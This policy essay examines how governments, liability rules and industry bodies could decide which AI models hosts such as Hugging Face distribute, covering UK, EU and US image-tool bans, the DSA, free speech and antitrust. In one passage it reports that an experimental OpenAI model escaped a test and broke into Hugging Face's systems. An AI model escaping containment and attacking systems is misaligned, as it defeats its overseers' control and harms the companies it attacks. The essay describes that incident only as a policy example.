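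Public accountability is another reason to prefer government. A regulator must answer to voters and to the courts, where a developer can challenge its decisions. SAFE's sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process". An uploader whom Hugging Face refuses has much weaker rights. However, accountability depends on the government publishing its reasons, and an informal request to delay a release leaves voters and courts with little to examine.

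### Slow laws, political pressure and capture

Governments are slow to regulate AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, warned that "freezing" rules in place won't work because AI changes faster than law. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he argued instead for a competitive market of independent verifiers.

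Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by setting the acceptable level of risk and the regulator's powers in law, and leaving the tests to an agency that can revise them every few months. Private verifiers could still do some of the testing, but competition between them could lower standards if developers choose and pay their own. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year.

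Political control is a more serious objection. A government that can block dangerous models can also block models it dislikes, or go easy on companies that support it. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June, AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation agenda complained that his ad hoc interventions were worse than anything President Biden had proposed. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House put its new Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence. The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

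The executives had an interest in lighter regulation, but their complaint is partly an argument for a proper law. A statute with a published limit, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does. It would not restrain a government that controls its courts, which is one reason for hosts in other countries to be wary of adopting that government's decisions.

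Some politicians also fear that limits would give China an advantage. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for AI bills, said it would be "extremely naive" to expect China to copy American restraint, according to White in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. This is a good argument against blocking an American model when an equally capable Chinese one is already available, because releasing the American model then adds little risk. The argument is much weaker when the American model would be the first with a dangerous ability. Guthrie also later supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

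Large companies may also shape the rules to serve themselves instead of the public. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had openly advocated since June.

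Capture could also produce rules that are too strict. A company that sells access to closed models would benefit if regulators blocked free competitors, and it could afford lawyers and testers that a small developer could not. The public should therefore be suspicious of large companies' proposals for either stricter or looser rules. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by publishing drafts that companies send them, paying for testing from a common levy, and hiring testers who do not depend on the laboratories for work. The risk of capture is a poor reason to return the decision to companies, because they would then control it directly.

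### Whether existing cyber law is enough

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks new limits may be unnecessary. He argued in September that existing cyber laws are probably sufficient to govern AI, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026). Two months earlier, an experimental OpenAI model had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. White quotes Delangue as saying that "whoever is responsible for cyberattacks" must be accountable, even when an AI agent carries them out.

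He does want some new rules. In August he called for companies to publicly report attacks by AI agents, but did not endorse a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or shut down a model that had escaped control, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

Hugging Face's experience partly supports his position. When its security staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards kept the models from processing the malicious code. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead because they could run it themselves. A limit that blocked GLM-5.2's release would have taken a useful tool away from the victim. Laws against hacking, by contrast, punish the attacker and leave the tool available to defenders.

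But these laws mostly work after the harm is done, and only when investigators can find someone to hold responsible. OpenAI was easy to identify once it disclosed what had happened, but a stranger who downloads a model and attacks a hospital from another country would be hard to identify. Cyber law also doesn't cover a model that helps someone make a biological virus. Delangue runs a company that would bear some of the cost of stricter rules, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

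Cyber law might be adequate for models that make ordinary hacking slightly easier, since defenders also benefit from them and the damage is usually repairable. But it is inadequate for a model that could help kill thousands of people, because no later punishment would make up for the release. It also doesn't specify which models a host should carry in either case.

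## Government duties and orders addressed to hosts

A government can also regulate hosts directly. In early 2024, Gorwa and Veale wrote that model hosts had no clear guidance from either the laws on online platforms or the laws on AI. Since then, the United Kingdom and the European Union have banned some image tools. Older platform laws also apply to model files but are poorly suited to them.

Governments have four main ways to reach a host. They can:

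- ban a class of model, so that supplying one is an offence;
- require a host to act once someone reports an illegal file;
- order the withdrawal of one particular model;
- make a host liable for harm unless it meets stated conditions, which lawyers call a safe harbour.

### Bans on tools that make sexual images

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "CSA image-generator". The term covers anything made or adapted "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. It includes programs, electronic information and services, so a file of model weights can qualify. The maximum sentence is five years.

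The offence was not yet in force on 25 August 2026. It will start in England and Wales only when ministers make regulations, and Scotland and Northern Ireland start their own versions separately.

UK law already banned abuse images made with AI, but not the models that produced them. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) explains that offenders fine-tune ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that traces such material, found a web page linking to models of 128 named victims.

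The factsheet says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act contains no such exemption, so whether this holds depends on how courts read "for use for". The offence probably does not cover a general image model, even if a test shows that the model can produce abuse images.

An ordinary supplier has a defence only if they did not know what they were supplying and had no "cause to suspect". Hosts get better protection, because a host that stores a user's upload commits no offence if it did not know at the time that the file was an image generator and promptly removes it on finding out. A host with good grounds for suspicion but no actual knowledge therefore seems to be safe. The Act also makes it a separate offence to run an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, an intention that an ordinary host does not have. This offence was also not in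 force in August.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, on "nudification" tools, has been in force in England and Wales since 29 June 2026. It bans making, adapting, supplying or offering a thing for use in creating fake intimate images of a person, with a maximum sentence of three years. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier was offering it for that use. The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the ban covers "apps, websites, AI models, bots and more", whether or not the people in the images consent. Hosts have the same protection as under section 72.

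Suppliers can defend themselves by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. A company that runs an image editor on its own servers could point to its filters. Someone who publishes weights would find the defence much harder to prove, because anyone who downloads them can remove the filters. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police non-statutory guidance on the offence.

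The EU's version, added to the prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act, took effect on 2 December 2026. One ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Another covers child sexual abuse material. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the bans apply to systems designed to produce such material and to systems whose lack of "reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards" makes such outputs "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible".

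A general photo editor can therefore break EU law even if nobody designed it to undress people. Most of the image-editing models that AI Forensics tested would undress people on request. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises developers of general image models to filter their training data and to screen both requests and outputs.

It is unclear how the EU ban applies to open weights. Article 5 covers AI *systems*, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system once someone adds, for example, a user interface. An image editor on Hugging Face Spaces is plainly a system, but a weights file alone may not be. It is also unclear what makes a safeguard "effective". If users must be unable to remove it, hardly any open image model can comply. If a removable filter is enough, the ban will do little once people have downloaded the model. Filtering the training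 data is more durable, though further training can undo that too.

Some US states have their own rules. A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. A host that carries millions of models could hardly have that sole intent. California's AB 621, in force since the same month, applies to companies that knowingly or recklessly help a deepfake pornography service operate. The law presumes that a supplier has done this if it keeps serving such a business for more than 30 days after receiving evidence about it.

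| Ban | In force | What brings a tool within it | When a host is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, child abuse images | Not by 25 August 2026 | Someone made or adapted it for this use | It knows and does not promptly remove the tool |
| UK, fake intimate images | 29 June 2026 | A reasonable person would think the supplier offers it for this use | It knows and does not promptly remove the tool |
| EU, both kinds of image | 2 December 2026 | Its purpose, or a lack of reasonable safeguards | It knows and does not act quickly |
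| Texas, both kinds of image | 1 January 2026 | The developer's or distributor's sole intent | It shares that intent |

An image editor with no safeguards and an innocent description could be illegal in the EU, of doubtful legality in England and legal in Texas. Hosts that followed the law perfectly would still make different decisions about whether to distribute it.

### Permission to test

Someone who tests whether a model produces child abuse images may commit a crime by producing one, so the UK added a "technology testing defence". Ministers can make regulations that let authorised testers check AI models for prohibited material without committing offences, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). This material includes child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, according to Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord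 Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that technology firms and child safety charities could become authorised testers.

A host cannot authorise itself to test whether a model produces abuse material, so it should not begin such tests on its own initiative. In the EU, an exemption from the ban on this material depends on each country's law, so a laboratory's work could be lawful in one member state and criminal in another. A standard for this harm should therefore let hosts rely on results from an authorised laboratory. Hosts can test more freely whether a model undresses adults in pictures, because they can use a picture of a person who does not exist, as AI Forensics did.

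### The Digital Services Act applied to a model file

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry other people's content. Suppose a woman in Spain discovers an image model on Hugging Face that a stranger trained on her photographs and advertised for making nude pictures. The DSA would work as follows:

1. **Scope.** Hugging Face stores files for users and makes them public, so it is an "online platform". The DSA applies because it serves people in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters.
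2. **Notice.** Hugging Face must let her report the model electronically. She gives the link, her reasons for thinking it illegal, her name and email address, and a statement that she is acting in good faith.
3. **Legality.** Staff decide whether the model is "illegal content".
4. **Knowledge.** Her notice gives the host actual knowledge if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination".
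5. **Action.** The host must then act "expeditiously" to keep its exemption from liability. The DSA sets no number of hours. A host that does nothing loses the exemption, but a court still needs some other law under which to hold it liable.
6. **Reasons and appeal.** Hugging Face tells her what it decided, and gives the uploader its reasons if it restricts the model. Either of them can complain to the company within six months or go to an outside dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. Small companies, generally those with fewer than 50 staff and up to €10 million in turnover, need not offer these appeals.

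The hardest step is establishing that the content is illegal. The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law "in itself or in relation to an activity". A weights file is information, so it can be illegal content, but the complainant has to identify a law that it breaks.

She might argue that the file contains illegal material. Gorwa and Veale note that models can memorise and reconstruct their training data. In copyright cases, courts have disagreed about whether this means a model contains copies of that data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts could make them output the lyrics. The same month, England's High Court held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model, were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs.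 A model trained on abuse images raises the same problem, since nobody can open its weights and see a picture.

It is easier to show that a law bans distributing the file. Article 5 now bans distributing a Space that undresses people in images, and may also ban distributing the weights behind it. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise distributing programs "designed or adapted primarily" for cyberattacks, if the distributor intends them to be used that way. This might cover a model advertised for ransomware, but probably not a general model that has only had its refusals removed.

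No comparable EU ban covers a general language model that could help someone make a virus. A report about such a model could contain excellent test results and still fail to show that the model is illegal. The DSA can apply a safety limit to hosts, but legislators have to set that limit in another law.

It also prohibits governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store. Hugging Face would therefore not have to search for other copies after removing the reported one. But in a 2019 case against Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice allowed a national court to order the removal of identical and equivalent posts, provided the company could find them without making its own assessment. Software can easily match identical model files, but deciding whether a retrained derivative is "equivalent" would take judgement.

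Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Hugging Face reported 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably below that threshold, although visitors without accounts also count toward it.

### A US law that reaches images but not models

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law of May 2025, requires platforms that mainly carry user content to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Both requirements took effect in May 2026.

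The law covers an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person, and a file of model weights is not a visual depiction. If the host is a covered platform, the person depicted could have the sample pictures on the model's page removed, but the model could stay up and people could keep using it to make new ones.

Congress could extend the law to models tailored to a real person. The 48-hour deadline would then need more thought, because a moderator can judge a picture by looking at it but may have to run a model to learn what it does. The deadline would still be reasonable for a model whose name and description make its purpose obvious.

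### Article 93 and the copies it misses

The European Commission has had powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it uses them in stages. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer under Article 91 of the AI Act and evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to its source code if necessary.

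Article 93 sets out what the Commission can request next:

- that the developer comply with its duties under the Act;
- that it reduce the risk, if the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk;
- that it restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, who can offer safety measures that the Commission then makes binding. A developer that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

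All of these steps concern the developer. Under the EU's treaties, a decision addressed to one company binds only that company. The developer of an open-weight model could comply by deleting its own pages, while copies that other people had uploaded stayed online. In the earlier example of a model on four hosts with 3,000 derivatives on each, a developer that had uploaded the four originals could delete them, but 12,000 derivatives would remain.

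A model's developer might not have the right to demand that hosts remove other people's copies. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable as long as users keep to its terms. OpenAI could ask hosts to take down copies, but they could lawfully refuse unless some other rule applied.

Anyone reporting the remaining copies under the DSA would have to argue that a model becomes illegal content once the Commission has told its developer to withdraw it. A host could reply that the person who uploaded the copy had not disobeyed any order. National authorities can send orders to hosts, and the DSA specifies what those orders must contain, but the authority still needs another law that makes the file illegal.

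The EU could close this gap by letting the Commission address a withdrawal order to hosts as well as the developer. A 2021 regulation set a precedent by letting national authorities order a host to remove a specific item of terrorist content within one hour. An order for models should include the digital fingerprints of the banned files and specify whether it covers derivatives, although finding those derivatives is a separate problem.

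### Liability and the fear of removing too much

A government could instead leave the decision to hosts and make them pay when they get it wrong. US law mostly does not do this. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It could defeat many claims under state laws such as California's, though it does not block federal criminal cases. A host has weaker protection when it runs a model itself, because it may then have helped to create any harmful image the model produces.

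The European and British safe harbours depend on what a host knows, which gives hosts a reason not to test the models they distribute. The DSA weakens this incentive by providing that a host does not lose its exemption merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith. But whatever the host finds counts as knowledge, and it must then act. A better safe harbour would require a few specific checks, such as testing the most popular image editors every month, and protect hosts that carried them out properly.

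Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that liability gives commercial actors an incentive to be careful but does not address non-commercial misuse. A host with assets will respond to the threat of a lawsuit, but an anonymous uploader probably won't.

The main objection is that hosts would remove too many lawful models. Suppose keeping an illegal model costs a host €100,000 in damages, while removing a lawful one costs it €100 in lost business. The host saves money by removing any model with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being illegal. If it had 100 models that each had a 1% chance of being illegal, it would remove them all, even though about 99 would be lawful. Its calculation would leave out the harm to the researchers and small firms who used those models.

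Copyright complaints have already had this effect, as when GitHub took down youtube-dl. The Take It Down Act gives platforms a stronger incentive to remove lawful material, because it protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith and gives the person who posted the image no formal way to have it restored. US copyright law, by contrast, has a counter-notice procedure, under which a platform generally restores material after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant sues.

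Lawmakers can reduce over-removal while still holding hosts liable. They could penalise a host for failing to follow the required procedure rather than for each honest mistake about a doubtful model. They could also limit immediate removal to clear cases and let a host restrict access to a doubtful model while it investigates. These changes would protect lawful models better than a general instruction to balance safety and openness, because they change what a cautious host's lawyers would advise. Some over-removal would remain, which is acceptable for tools that make abuse images, but wrongly removing general coding models would do much more harm.

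Another objection, from Gomes, is that restrictions without supervised alternatives may push people towards services with less oversight. The evidence is mostly indirect. It includes the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited AI tools. Neither measures what happens after a host removes a model. There is more direct evidence from Civitai, whose deleted models users re-uploaded to Hugging Face, but Hugging Face is another large host that could have applied the same rule. Displacement is therefore partly an argument for binding all the major hosts at once.

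### Whether model weights are protected speech

In the United States, someone who wanted to publish a banned model could invoke the First Amendment. Courts have accepted part of this argument for software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

But this protection still allows some regulation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from publishing a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech, but reasoned that the order targeted what the program did. A rule of this kind must serve a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

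Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because nobody can learn a method by reading billions of numbers the way a programmer can by reading code. But researchers do study weights, and a developer may publish them partly to demonstrate an idea, so a court could reasonably give them some protection.

Under the reasoning in *Corley*, a ban on models tailored to undress real people has a good chance of surviving. A ban on every abliterated model would be harder to defend, because it would also take lawful tools away from security testers. A ban on models that mock politicians should fail, since its purpose would be to suppress a message. Lawmakers therefore have both legal and practical reasons to define a banned class by a measured ability and a specific harm.

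European law leaves more room for restrictions. The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows limits necessary to prevent crime or protect other people's rights. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice (2026) wrote a memorandum on how the nudification offence fits with the Convention.

The speech argument can also help a cautious host. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be protected expression. If that protection extends to model hosts, the US government would struggle to force a host to carry a model the host considers dangerous.

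### What government would need for consistent hosting

A government that wants every host to reach the same decision must first define precisely which models it means. "Models that someone has fine-tuned to produce sexual images of an identifiable person" is much easier to apply than "harmful image models". The definition should state whether it covers derivatives of those models. It should also state whether it covers bare weights, which the EU's ban leaves unclear.

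Hosts need either a test they can run or a list of banned files. A test suits image editors, because hosts can run it cheaply and new editors appear every day. For models that could help with biological weapons, a list is better, because the tests are expensive and may rely on secret information. The regulator would test each model once and send every host the fingerprints of the files it had banned, so hosts would not have to repeat the tests or interpret the results.

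The deadline for removing a model should be a specific number of hours or days. If a model gets 5,000 downloads a day on each of two hosts, and one host interprets "expeditiously" as one day while the other interprets it as ten, the slower host will distribute 45,000 more copies. A host could remove a file on a regulator's list within 24 hours, since software can identify matching files. It would need longer to investigate a complaint about an unlisted model, but could suspend downloads in the meantime if the danger were severe.

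If a host meets these duties, victims should not be able to sue it over a banned file that it removed on time, and uploaders should not be able to sue it for obeying the order. The host should lose this protection if it ignores the list or knowingly lets the same uploader upload the same file again.

Uploaders need a way to appeal, and for a listed model the appeal should go to the regulator or a court instead of to each host. If each host heard its own appeal, one might restore the model while others kept it down. The regulator should give the uploader its reasons, offer a second test by a different laboratory, and decide within a fixed period. If the uploader wins, the regulator should remove the model from the list and notify every host, and hosts could then carry it again.

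## Standards set by industry bodies

Hosts could also agree on a standard themselves, without waiting for a law. Several industry bodies have published guidance or commitments on AI safety, and most of the best-known hosts have taken part in at least one of these bodies, directly or through their owners. So far the bodies have asked little of hosts and have few ways to make them comply.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind a company

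Companies join industry bodies or sign their commitments voluntarily, but a public promise has some legal weight. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false promise to customers as a deceptive practice. This only works if the promise is specific. A regulator can check whether a host tested its 50 most popular image editors every month, but not whether it "took safety seriously".

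Industry standards bind companies more tightly when contracts require them. Businesses that accept card payments must follow PCI DSS, a data-security standard written by a council that five card companies founded. The card companies impose it mainly through contracts with banks, which pass the requirement on to shops. A shop that doesn't comply can be charged fees or lose the ability to take cards. A payment or cloud company could require hosts to follow a model-safety standard in the same way. That would be fairer than the sudden pressure payment companies put on Civitai, because the host would know the rule in advance.

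Someone also has to check compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that AI developers' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

If a member fails to meet the standards, the body can publicise the failure or expel the member. Expulsion is a penalty only if membership is worth something. OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokers, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. But US law requires almost every broker that deals with the public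 to belong to FINRA, so a broker that is expelled has to stop dealing with the public. A government agency also approves FINRA's rules. The three AI companies plan to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. An AI company that left the new body could carry on as before.

The White House has also chosen voluntary promises for now. In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan that includes independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the plan as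 a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The signatories made these promises as developers. Nvidia may soon own Hugging Face, but its promise to audit its own frontier work would not give Hugging Face a standard for deciding which of other people's models to carry.

### Partnership on AI's guidance for hosts

Srikumar and colleagues wrote the earliest detailed proposal for hosts in 2024, as guidance for Partnership on AI. They recommend that hosts moderate continuously and use structured forms so that staff can handle many reports. Staff reviewing a model would check whether its documentation covers the training data, known limitations, likely misuse and any safety testing. Hosts could also keep a list of the licences they will enforce, because many licences are too vague to enforce consistently.

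For some models, a host could do the same review before publication, using a public checklist. The guidance does not specify which models should get this review. Under the guidance, hosts should also decide in advance when they would withdraw a model, and publish regular reports with total usage and the number of violations. For models that people download and run themselves, hosts rather than developers are responsible for this reporting, although a host sees little of what happens after a download.

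Srikumar and colleagues doubted that review before upload would suit models developed in public from the start, and they worried that it could turn hosts into publishers. The second concern is more serious in Europe than in the United States. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that an online marketplace could lose its liability protection if it helped sellers promote their offers or improve how they were presented, because it would no longer be neutral. A host that approved each model before upload might face a similar argument. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects a service even when it chooses what to carry.

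A host could avoid much of this problem by checking only whether the uploader has completed the required entries, without endorsing their contents. A more basic weakness of the guidance is that reviewers read about a model instead of testing it, so an uploader who fills in every field with false information would pass.

It is hard to tell which companies have adopted the guidance, because Partnership on AI presented it as insights from a workshop and did not ask companies to sign it. GitHub co-hosted the workshop, but the document thanks no experts from Hugging Face or Civitai. All three hosts take complaints and remove models, as the guidance recommends, but they already did so before 2024. In October 2025, the child-protection non-profit Thorn found in *Safety by Design* that hosts were still not consistently evaluating other people's models before publishing them, and called hosting an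 "untapped" point at which to prevent harm.

### Two alliances with other priorities

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading developers set up in 2023. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. Microsoft owns GitHub, but the hosting services Hugging Face and Civitai are not members. A new member must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also help fund the Forum for at least three years. A company that mainly stores other people's models would struggle to meet the first condition.

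The Frontier Model Forum has published 23 issue briefs and technical reports, on subjects such as biosafety thresholds and outside assessments. None of the titles listed in its *Publications* mentions hosts or open weights, but hosts could still borrow from this work when they choose tests. *FMF Information Sharing* describes the warnings that members exchange about threats and dangerous capabilities, and these would help hosts even more. If a member discovered that a popular open-weight model gave unexpectedly good advice on making a pathogen, Hugging Face would need to know at least as urgently as OpenAI.

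The Open Secure AI Alliance, launched in July 2026, includes more hosts. Its founding members include Hugging Face and Microsoft, as well as Nvidia, Cisco, IBM and the Linux Foundation, according to w.media's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says the mission is to ensure that defenders have open tools "they can trust and control". It cites the July attack on Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

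Hugging Face's contribution is Safetensors, a file format for weights, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Loading a model in some older formats can run hidden code, and Safetensors prevents this. Like Hugging Face's malware scan, it protects only the person who downloads a model. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says the alliance also aims to make open models safer to build and deploy. A group that exists to promote open models is badly placed to tell its members which ones to refuse. It could more easily agree on technical matters, such as a common format for safety results.

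| Initiative | Hosts or their owners taking part | What it offers or asks of hosts | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI guidance | GitHub | Moderation, optional review before upload, withdrawal policies, reports | Each host's own policies |
| Frontier Model Forum | Microsoft | Research on testing and thresholds, written mainly for developers | Members' published safety policies |
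| Open Secure AI Alliance | Hugging Face, Microsoft | Tools for cyber defence | The tools themselves |
| Safety by Design | Civitai, Microsoft | To minimise the hosting of models that generate child abuse images | Companies' unaudited reports |

Alibaba, which runs ModelScope, does not appear among the named participants in any of the four.

### Safety by Design and what its reports show

Safety by Design, the last initiative in the table, is the only one that includes a promise about hosting other people's models and regular reports on whether companies keep it. Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, launched it in April 2024 to prevent AI from producing sexual images of children. Eleven companies have signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Hugging Face helped write the paper that set out the principles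 but is not on Thorn's list of signatories.

The companies promised to assess their own models before hosting them, but their promise about other people's models is weaker. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) reproduces the wording, which commits them to host other people's work responsibly, carry as few models as possible that generate child abuse images, and have clear rules against such models. It sets no test or limit, so each host must decide for itself what is enough to keep the promise.

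Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model, shows how much this leaves open. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports that researchers have confirmed the model can generate abuse images, and that in November 2024 it was the most popular base model among offenders on the dark web. On a strict reading, Civitai should have removed it and all its derivatives, but Civitai kept them and worked on a technique for suppressing the harmful ability. By April 2025 it was using this technique on models that it ran itself, but not on every version that people could download.

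Civitai did make progress where it controlled the machines. The first report, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024), found that Civitai had no automatic check on the images its hosted models produced. By January 2025 it was scanning all of them, with a reported accuracy of 75% to 80%. It had also detected 252,511 prompts that broke its rules on child abuse imagery, or 0.027% of all requests. Such figures are valuable because outsiders have no other way to learn how often people try to generate this imagery.

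Civitai made less progress on downloads. By April 2025 it had removed 282 models after discovering that they could produce abuse images or other sexual exploitation of children, up from 198 three months earlier. It still did not test new models before publishing them, citing a shortage of hardware. It relied on automated checks of names, tags and sample images, and on reports from users. But users who reported a model had to prove that it had produced an illegal image, which they could do only by committing a crime unless someone else had already posted such an image.

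The companies supplied all of these figures, and Thorn did not audit them. Portnoff and Simpson let companies either answer a survey or point to reports they had already published, as Microsoft did. They listed a company's remaining gaps only if it had agreed to that analysis, so Civitai looks worse than companies that disclosed less. Making the most open companies look worse gives the others a reason to withhold information.

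The only visible consequence for Civitai was publicity, and it remained a signatory. A few weeks after the reporting period ended, it banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them under pressure from payment companies. The two figures concern different harms, so they are not directly comparable, but Civitai moved much faster when it risked losing its income.

### Companies that profit from the models they judge

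Members of an industry body have a financial interest in its decisions. A host gains users and subscriptions from popular models, including dangerous ones, and a developer wants hosts to carry its own releases.

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face would sharpen this conflict. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the platform, and it also sells the chips people use to run all kinds of models. It could lose chip sales if Hugging Face refused to distribute a popular model, even one made by another company.

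The sale has not closed. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026), the US Justice Department is asking about the sale, Nvidia's other acquisitions and investments, and whether Nvidia has put improper pressure on customers. The site adds that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. Because the department is examining competition rather than safety, letting the sale proceed would not show that Nvidia is a suitable judge of which models are too dangerous to distribute.

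Huang has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting open models "from every model builder" and will not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. This addresses the fear that Nvidia would favour its own products, but not the risk that it would be too lenient with everyone. A developer whose model Hugging Face refused could also quote the promise in its complaint. However, Huang expects Nvidia's engineers to improve safety and model evaluation on the platform. Hugging Face has said it is technically unable to filter requests across all its Spaces, and Nvidia could afford to work on that.

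Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain customers if their new standards body persuaded hosts to refuse free competing models, even though OpenAI and Google also release some open-weight models. Putting both kinds of company on one board might keep either from dominating, but they could also agree on a standard that suits them both and leaves the burden on small uploaders, who would have no seat.

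In 1980, an American fire-safety association was due to vote on a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, in its electrical code. Steel conduit makers and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that a steel company involved in the campaign was not immune from an antitrust lawsuit.

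### When an agreement to refuse a model may be illegal

A host that decides alone to refuse a model rarely has a problem with competition law, but hosts that agree to refuse models together might. The US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both prohibit agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, which can include joint refusals to deal with a company. Suppose Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai agree to refuse any model that fails a certain test, and a start-up's model fails. The start-up would lose its main routes to users because of a deal between other companies, one of which may own a rival model.

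A standard meant to protect the public can still violate antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. It would probably be more receptive to a standard that tests a product's safety, since courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. The hosts would still have to show that the test was sound and that they had applied it fairly.

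AI companies already face a lawsuit over cooperation much looser than a joint standard. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The claim may well fail, because companies are generally free to argue in public for a policy. The subscribers must first prove that an agreement existed, whereas someone suing hosts over a joint standard could produce the signed document.

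One answer would be to exempt safety agreements from competition law. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense, because an exemption broad enough to cover every agreement labelled "safety" would also protect companies that wanted to keep out a cheaper rival.

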